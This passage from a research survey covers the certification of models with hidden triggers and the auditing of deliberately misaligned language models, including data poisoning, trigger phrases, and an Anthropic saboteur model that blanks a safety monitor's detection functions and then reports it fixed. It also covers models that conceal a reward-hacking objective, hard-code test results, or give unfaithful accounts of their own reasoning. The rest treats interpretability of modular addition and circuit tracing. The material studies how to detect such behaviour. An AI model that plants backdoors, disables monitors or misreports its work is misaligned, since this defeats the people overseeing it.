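3. f′ is less accurate than f on P′ by at least γ.

The proof uses a dormant feature, one that is always zero during certification. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on two features and approves those with a positive score. The first feature, x₁, is 1 for a high income and −1 for a low one. The second, x₂, is 1 if the application contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that people with high incomes always repay and people with low incomes never do. The sound model's score is 3x₁, and the compromised model's is 3x₁ + 4x₂.

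| Income | Phrase | Sound model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 3, approve | 3, approve |
| Low | No | −3, reject | −3, reject |
| High | Yes | 3, approve | 7, approve |
| Low | Yes | −3, reject | 1, approve |

The phrase never appears in the certification data, so only the first two rows occur. The models give identical scores on those rows, so every statistic computed from their predictions is the same for both. After deployment, applicants learn about the phrase, and it appears in 40% of applications. Half of those applications come from people with low incomes, and the compromised model wrongly approves them, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

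The sensitivity profiles are (3, 0) and (3, 4), so the compromised model's fidelity is

(3 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (3 × 5) = 0.6.

A weight of 40 instead of 4 would lower fidelity to about 0.07 without changing any decision in the table. With a weight of 2, fidelity would be 0.83, but the phrase would never get anyone approved. So fidelity shows that the models differ, but it doesn't measure how much harm that difference does.

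Therefore, no test of the certification samples can tell the two models apart. A test that flags the compromised model 95% of the time flags the sound one just as often.

The theorem does not rule out checks that run after deployment, since these receive inputs from P′. A sound checker for single answers, like the one for greatest common divisors, would still reject a wrong answer that a hidden trigger caused. The bank has no such checker, because nobody can prove on the day of the application that the applicant will repay the loan.

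### Features that are nearly dormant

Real features are rarely zero in every case, so Shakhovska and colleagues add a second theorem for features that vary only slightly on the certification data, with a standard deviation of at most ε. As ε shrinks, the gap between the two models' prediction-side certificates shrinks towards zero, but the gap in fidelity remains. In their simulation, coverage differed by less than 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, and fidelity differed by about 0.4 throughout.

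If one certification application in 1,000 contained the phrase, ε would be about 0.03. The compromised model would be wrong on one application in 2,000, and a test on 500 applications would have a 78% chance of finding no error. But with 20,000 applications, the certifier would expect to find ten errors. Unlike a fully dormant feature, a nearly dormant one will show up in a large enough sample.

Shakhovska and colleagues state this result for every prediction-side certificate, which is too broad. A certificate that passes only models with no errors on P would pass the sound model and fail the compromised one, however rare the phrase was. Their proof relies on a Lipschitz bound, which applies to certificates that change gradually with the predictions.

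### A poisoned classifier

To test the theorem, Shakhovska and colleagues first built a synthetic example with 12 features, one of them dormant. The sound and compromised models had the same accuracy (82.4%), coverage and calibration error. When the dormant feature became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

They also trained a linear classifier on 30,066 messages from Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which messages readers would forward most. To simulate an attack, they added a rare phrase to some of the popular training messages, so that the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of popularity. When 80% of the popular training messages contained the phrase, the classifier labeled unpopular messages with the phrase added as popular 88% of the time, up from 28% without poisoning. Coverage stayed at its 90% target. Accuracy on validation data that matched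 the poisoned training data rose from 73% to 89%, because the phrase made the task easier. In a second run, they certified the classifier on clean messages, as the theorem assumes, and coverage again barely changed.

Their explanation measure, 1 − F, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. They call it the only measure that tracked the attack, with a correlation of 0.79 with the attack's success. But the accuracy they report also rose, and its correlation with the attack's success was 0.80. A certifier might take rising accuracy as good news, but one who found it suspicious would have had an equally good signal. Their limit for the explanation measure is 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned classifier would have passed. In their tests without an attack, a classifier trained on 2,400 messages also scored 0.18.

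Other experiments are meant to show that prediction and explanation certificates fail independently. As the messages to be classified became more recent, coverage fell from 93% to 82% and the explanation measure stayed the same. That measure could hardly have changed, because it describes weights that the classifier learned once, in January. When the training set shrank from 4,000 messages to 300, the explanation measure rose from 0.13 to 0.33 and coverage stayed above its target. But accuracy, which is also a prediction certificate, fell from 87% to 72%.

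The hardest test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model adapted to the same task. With a trigger phrase in a fifth of one class's training examples, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanation audit also missed the trigger, because it measured the model's sensitivity only on messages without the phrase. In a linear classifier, an auditor can read a feature's weight even when the feature is inactive. A language model has no single weight for a phrase, so the auditor has to know where to look and may miss the trigger even with access to the weights.

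### Choosing the inputs

According to Shakhovska and colleagues, detecting the compromise "provably requires" information about the model's structure. They recommend that models outsiders can reach only through a vendor's interface be certified instead in a setting with access to the internals.

But the theorem restricts the certifier to data sampled from P, and someone who can query the model can choose other inputs. In the loan example, a single made-up application with a low income and the phrase is enough to tell the models apart, because the sound model rejects it and the compromised one approves it. If the interface returns scores, the auditor can also estimate the sensitivity. Changing x₂ from 0 to 1 moves the compromised model's score from −3 to 1, so its sensitivity to x₂ is 4. The theorem therefore shows that predictions on sampled data are not enough, but it doesn't show that an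 auditor must look inside the model.

The sensitivity measure also gives less information about a model's internals than the word "structure" suggests. Like a certificate made of input features, it depends only on the function the model computes. A program that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ directly and one that computes 4(x₁ + x₂) and then subtracts x₁ both have sensitivities of 3 and 4 at every input. The measure distinguishes the sound model from the compromised one because their functions differ on inputs outside the certification data.

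In practice, the input that matters is hard to find. An auditor can try all four combinations of two binary features, but nobody can list everything a user might type to a language model.

### Saboteurs that don't hide

Researchers study this search in auditing games. One group trains a model to have some unwanted behaviour, and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran one at Anthropic with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign.

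The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, though the sabotage spread to some other coding tasks. Treutlein and colleagues note that such models should be hard to tell from benign ones without the kind of inputs on which they misbehave. An automated auditor therefore had to invent suitable tasks. From about 700 starting instructions, it produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work. In one, a model had to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed. The monitor might well have passed a check that it no longer crashed.

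A human auditor with two hours to examine the results identified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a chance above 97% of trying to sabotage the company, and each benign model a chance below 50%. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor had flagged nearly all the individual acts of sabotage, but they were hard to see in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. The human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

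The auditors found the difference by choosing inputs and reading transcripts, which included some of the models' written reasoning. They did not examine internal values. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the game easier.

### A model with a hidden objective

An earlier game did include concealment. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Developers train reward models to predict which responses people will prefer, then use them to score a language model's responses during training.

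Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the procedure and repeat it on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model first reads synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewards it for acting on most of these biases, and a last stage teaches it not to reveal the objective. One of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to any response that admits such flaws, so the model also pursues the objective by hiding it.

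Five of the biases never come up in the later training, but the replicated model exploited those too, having only read about them. An auditor who noticed the film recommendations and the decimal places would have a list of habits, but couldn't use it to predict what the model would do with a bias that isn't on it. An auditor who knew the hidden objective could predict that as well, so the objective supports more of the "what if" claims that Woodward asks of an explanation.

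*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. It is hard to say how much of that success came from looking inside the model, because the sparse autoencoder used to audit the model's internals had been trained on the planted documents. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that people can try to interpret. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later had automated agents play the same game, and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

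Suppose an internal feature is active whenever the model recommends a film, and also on text about reward models. An auditor who searches the training data for "reward model" will find documents that spell out the biases. The feature provides the search term, but most of the explanation comes from the documents, which a lucky search might have found without the feature. Comparing internal evidence with evidence from outputs would require withholding the training data in both cases. The planted documents also make the search more likely to succeed than usual, because a real model's training data may not describe its hidden aims.

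The replication is a partial test. In the original game, investigators could get past the concealment in two ways. Having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods almost never worked after the model had learned to hide its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents. Among the 20 most active features at one position in the prompts, they found one that became active when the model quoted country populations in brackets, added decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote.

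The researchers knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. In the original Llama model, the feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms and writing about machine learning. Showing that it causes the film recommendations would take an intervention, such as suppressing the feature and seeing whether the recommendations stop.

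### Comparing tools for audits

AuditBench comes closer to a clean comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In each condition it received one extra tool, and none of the tools searched the training data.

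With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of raw text, outside the usual chat format, for the audited model to continue. When the tool instead required the investigator to write the fragments itself, the investigator did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

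Tools that read or changed internal values helped with some models and hurt with others. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One of these tools, which pushed the model's internal values towards honesty, led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads. For the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

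One of the 14 behaviours resembles a dormant feature. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so a test without such researchers would miss it. None of the internal tools helped to find it. With a tool that got the model to write the user's side of conversations, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data, and the investigator checked how it treated such users. So even a tool that uses only outputs can provide information from the training data, if the model reproduces some of it.

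These results don't show that outputs are always the better evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours trained in so narrowly may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools. They also cite a game in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. And the task in AuditBench is to describe a behaviour, which means describing how outputs depend on inputs.

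Even for that task, evidence about the right part of the model is not enough by itself. In one of the 14 behaviours, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting the code as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the behaviour.

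## Two ways a network can do modular addition

Researchers have come closest to a complete mechanistic explanation in small networks trained only on addition modulo p. This means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, dividing the sum by p and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with p = 12. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

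Anyone can check an answer by doing the sum. A lookup table that stores the answer for every pair (113² = 12,769 entries for p = 113) would pass this check every time, so the check can't show whether a network calculates its answers or looks them up.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They found that it places numbers on circles and adds their angles.

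With p = 7, each number n is n/7 of a full turn around a circle from a starting point. The number 3 is at 3/7 of a turn and 5 is at 5/7. Adding them gives 8/7 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 1/7, the position of 1. The network doesn't have to divide by 7 to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

The network doesn't store the angle itself. It stores the position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, and combines them according to two identities from trigonometry:

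cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The coordinates of 3 are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78), the coordinates of 1.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. The whole number k is a frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 6 go round the circle once, and with k = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. The network uses several circles and adds up their scores. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, two circles give these scores:

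| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one circle, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. The second circle raises the lead to 1.60, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other. With p = 113, the lead from one circle would be only about 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

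### Changing the network's parts

Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the network's parameters and internal values. They then tested their account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas the account predicts, and by removing parts. They report most results as loss, which is higher when the network assigns lower probability to the correct answers. The intact network's loss was about 0.00000024.

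| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | Loss rises 3%, accuracy stays the same |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the final scores | Loss rises significantly |
| Remove everything else from the final scores | Loss falls 70% |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron values that carry the five frequencies | Loss falls 50% |
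| Remove those ten combinations | Loss rises to 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73, so the last change makes the network perform worse than random guessing.

These interventions distinguish the network from a lookup table. Suppose a table gives the correct answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Those scores contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Removing the network's five frequencies would lower the correct answer's score to about 0.91 and raise no other answer's score above 0.09, so the table would still get every pair right.

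For part of its training, the network was much like a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. In the first 1,400 rounds, it memorised them and did badly on the rest. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, its loss hardly changed on either group. But removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, so it was already moving from memorised answers to circles. Its performance on the other pairs improved suddenly only after that, which is known as grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning, describes the jump as the point at which a slowly forming mechanism becomes visible in the test results. Checking the network's outputs on the training pairs would not have revealed the change from memorised answers to circles.

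The account is not quite complete. The formula with five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 79 neurons don't fit the pattern closely. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduces the loss to about a fifth of its original value, so the formula describes a cleaner version of the network. The formula is enough to explain why the answers are correct, but explaining a rare mistake might require the part it leaves out.

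### Averaging instead of adding

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. They compared two networks that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always count equally. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Ordinary attention can do this but fixed attention can't, yet both networks learned the task.

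The Pizza starts with the same circles but takes the midpoint of the two positions. For 3 and 5 with p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 4/7 of a turn. Doubling that angle gives 8/7 of a turn, the same position as 1/7, so the answer is 1.

The doubling is necessary because 0 and 1 also add to 1, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 1/14 of a turn. Doubling brings both angles to 1/7 of a turn. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the region nearest to that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

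A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its neurons can compute absolute values, since each one passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero.

The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 0.62 for 3 and 5, but only 0.22 for 0 and 3, which are almost opposite each other on the circle. When the distance is that short, small errors could easily change the answer. On the circle with k = 2, however, 0 and 3 are neighbours and the distance is 0.90. Using several circles can therefore compensate for pairs that have a short distance on one of them.

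Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the networks' representation of the inputs. With one circle left, the network with fixed attention was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles left, it was right on 91.4% of pairs, while the network with ordinary attention was right on all of them. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

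The intact networks give the same answers, so checks on answers can't tell them apart, but their scores differ. Zhong and colleagues compare how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. An auditor could compute this ratio without access to the internals if the interface returned scores. The ratio would only be a clue to the mechanism, because a lookup table could store either network's scores.

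Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch between the two procedures, with some possible hybrids near the boundary. Many networks fit neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments met the threshold for arranging the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the paper describes but doesn't explain in detail.

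### One algorithm or two

Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

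A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so a network uses approximate groups instead. Each frequency gives high scores to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the answer is the number that scores high on every circle. In the table for 3 + 5, the k = 1 row has positive scores for 0, 1 and 2, and the k = 2 row has positive scores for 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 has positive scores in both rows.

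McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer of both kinds of network fit the same formula, a wave in a plus a wave in b. The number of frequencies grows roughly as the logarithm of p, as their theory predicts. But they compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with a queue or a linked list, so the Clock and the Pizza could still be different implementations of the same algorithm.

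The same group rejects that difference too in a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the values entering each group. In both networks these values filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas adding the angles would have put them all on the circumference. After similar measurements on hundreds of other networks, they conclude that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it "does not occur naturally in practice".

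If this is right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described the circles and the final scores, but the network does most of its multiplying later than in the Clock account. Their interventions could not have revealed this, because they changed the neurons' outputs and the final scores, where both accounts predict waves in a + b, and did not test whether the attention or the neurons had produced those waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that, for each neuron in a network with two layers of parameters, the angle in the second layer is twice the angle in the first, much as the Pizza doubles the angle of the midpoint.

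Some of the contrast remains even in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own data. They found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also carry a term in a + b, so the attention does a little of the multiplying. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures compares how sensitive a score is to each of the two inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the gap between the two kinds of network on this measure a "very strong difference" in their table, although they call the distance small in their text. No single measure sorts every network correctly. The evidence fits a difference of degree in how much the attention contributes and how strongly the scores depend on a − b.

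Other researchers still use the old names. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes Nanda and colleagues' network as a Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses Zhong and colleagues' ratio and gets 0.976 to 0.990 for its networks, well on the Clock side. It also shows that a good fit is weak evidence for either algorithm, since the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial Pizza scores, and vice versa. A better test is whether adding Pizza terms to the Clock formula improves the fit. Those terms raise the explained share of variance by 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores, but by at most 0.0012 for the paper's networks.

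### Testing a proposed mechanism

In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a definition of the explanations that researchers like Nanda look for. Such an explanation must describe the trained model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give the causal steps from input to output, and make claims that could be shown to be false. The Clock account meets this definition, and the dispute over where the network multiplies shows that its claims can be tested.

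Causal abstraction is a general method for such tests. Researchers write the hypothesis as a simple algorithm, state which of the network's internal values correspond to each of the algorithm's variables, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory, which allows for degrees of faithfulness.

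Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 7, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two, holds their sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. On the input 3, 5, 2, the sum of the first two is 1 and the answer is 3. On the input 1, 3, 5, that sum is 4 and the answer is 2. The researcher runs the network on 3, 5, 2 again, but replaces those neurons' values with their values from the 1, 3, 5 run. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should now compute 4 + 2 and answer 6. If the neurons instead hold the sum of the last two numbers, it should compute 3 + 1 and answer 4. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

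Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a researcher who tests the wrong match between a hypothesis's variables and a network's internal values can miss structure that is there. A poor choice of coordinates can also hide structure. An earlier study of networks trained to multiply modulo p found all frequencies in use, whereas networks trained to add use only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are in their usual order, a simple pattern in the exponents looks like a mixture of many frequencies.

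Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a hypothesis about how a model works. The hypothesis implies that some internal values could come from a different input without affecting the model's behaviour, so the researcher swaps those values and checks whether the behaviour changes. Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small language model and to a network that decides whether brackets are balanced. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one of many methods that fit within causal abstraction.

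Suppose someone claims that a network that adds modulo 7 keeps only the sum of its two inputs after its first steps. Replacing the internal values from 3 and 5 with those from 0 and 1 should then leave the output unchanged, because both pairs sum to 1 modulo 7. In a Pizza network with one circle, the swap would keep the answer at 1 but raise its score from 0.62 to 0.90. The claim would therefore pass a test that compares only answers and fail one that compares scores.

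### Incompatible explanations that pass

Even with a fixed test, more than one explanation may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list and test the candidate explanations. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute it, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". On the inputs 1 and 1, both output 0, but the first computes a 1 for "a or b" and then cancels it, while the second computes two 0s.

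The XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for it and found that each matched several places in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. When they started instead with circuits that compute XOR on their own, they found many, each with several consistent interpretations.

This is partly because the task is small. With only two binary inputs, the network normally produces four sets of internal values, and many interpretations can fit four cases. Larger networks and tasks might leave fewer interpretations that fit.

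*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that size alone is not enough. Most studies require a simple, linear relation between a network's internal values and an algorithm's variables. The paper proves that without this requirement, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal values. A sufficiently complicated map could then recognise each input from its internal values and look up the correct value of the algorithm's variable, so the lookup table would be in the researcher's map instead of the network.

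They also mapped the internal values of language models with random, untrained parameters to an algorithm for a simple task. The task is to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although the models couldn't do the task. The measure depends only on what a model outputs after internal values are swapped, so a flexible map can score well by picking out values that lead to the right name.

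Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but the test then depends on networks storing information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of exceptions. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In their experiments, though, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that simplicity is a useful clue. The account of modular addition does well by this standard, since Nanda and colleagues can read the coordinates of the sum from fixed linear combinations of the neurons' values.

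Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to non-uniqueness. A pragmatist could accept more than one explanation as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. That may be enough for an engineer, but two explanations that fit every intervention tried so far can predict different results for the next one. Those who want a single explanation can adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to support the same explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns some criteria into statistical tests, including whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it contains unnecessary parts.

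Another response is that many explanations don't compete. The approximate remainder theorem and the Pizza can both be true of one network, because the first describes the network's strategy and the second describes how the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues accept this, and count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. Their two XOR algorithms meet that condition.

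Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks, though its severity varies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neuron groups that researchers would report for language models from three families. It finds that alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way. The resulting circuits differ and are not functionally interchangeable, so they can't all describe the same mechanism. This matters if a company files one of them with a regulator.

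### Whether these explanations only pass a test

A test of a mechanism is a kind of checker that takes a network, an algorithm and a map between them, and accepts or rejects the match. The checker for greatest common divisors is sound because it never accepts a wrong answer. Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps would accept almost any algorithm, so passing would be almost no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Two incompatible algorithms can pass even with the simpler maps that Méloux and colleagues used.

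But these tests examine the network's internal values, which output-level checks do not. The interventions also support claims about what would happen if those values changed, which Woodward's account requires of a mechanistic explanation.

Passing a test supports an explanation more strongly when the alternatives would have failed it. Removing frequencies gives strong evidence that the network uses circles, because a memorised table would have reacted differently. It gives weak evidence that attention does the multiplying, because a Pizza network with the same frequencies would also have stopped working without them. An explanation can therefore pass as a whole even though the evidence for some of its parts is weak.

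Researchers can test a small network on all 12,769 inputs, and a proof that uses the mechanism can replace some of that testing. But they can't test every intervention, because internal values can vary continuously and in any combination.

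## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Unlike the networks in the last section, which learned only one task, a language model learns to add along with everything else it does, and people can ask it how it got its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

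This account works as a certificate for the answer. Anyone who knows column addition can check each step, and if every step is right, so is the sum. But the model wrote the account after the answer, so the written steps can't have caused the 95, just as the written Bézout coefficients couldn't have caused the greatest common divisor. The model might still have carried a 1 internally. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and concluded that the model estimates the size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another.

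### Features

Besides attention, a transformer like Claude 3.5 Haiku has multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. A single neuron in these layers often responds to several unrelated things. This may be because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for getting around this. A second network, called a transcoder, is trained to imitate the MLP layers using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The sparse autoencoders used in the auditing games also produce features, but they only reproduce a set of internal values, while a transcoder imitates the calculation that turns an MLP layer's input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already explored transcoders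 that each imitate a single layer. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

A feature can detect a combination of digits, such as 6 and 9, because it adds up its weighted inputs and stays at zero unless the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, and the feature receives 3 if the first number ends in 6 and 2 if the second ends in 9. For 36 + 59 the total is 5, so the feature is active. For 36 + 58 the total is 3, and for 35 + 59 it is 2, so the feature stays at zero in both cases.

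Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (a penalty for active features).

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the outputs of the real MLP layers and the outputs that the features produce, summed over the layers. λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading passages in which it is active. For addition, they can instead run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature is active. The plots showed that several features had been mislabeled. For example, Ameisen and colleagues had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text.

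### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with the features and call the result a replacement model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. The features match Claude 3.5 Haiku less closely, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

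To study a particular prompt, the researchers add whatever the features failed to reproduce as separate error terms, and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The corrections guarantee this exact match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose the original model computes x² and the replacement computes 2x. On the input 3, they return 9 and 6, and adding a correction of 3 to the replacement makes them agree. If x rises to 4, the original returns 16 and the replacement, with the same correction, returns 11. Researchers therefore have to change something in the original model and see whether it responds as the replacement predicts.

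### The graph for one sum

An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement model arrives at one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another:

contribution = activity of the source × weight of the connection.

If the feature for numbers ending in 6 has an activity of 2 and its connection has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 2 × 1.5, which is the 3 in the example above. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these contributions add up, so the researchers can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. A full graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that matter least. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group features with similar roles by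 hand.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the approximate size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. The estimate therefore only has to be roughly right for the two paths to settle on 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of medium precision.)

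The features for combinations of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why some step of this kind is necessary. A feature's input before the threshold is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, say p(a) + q(b). So

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

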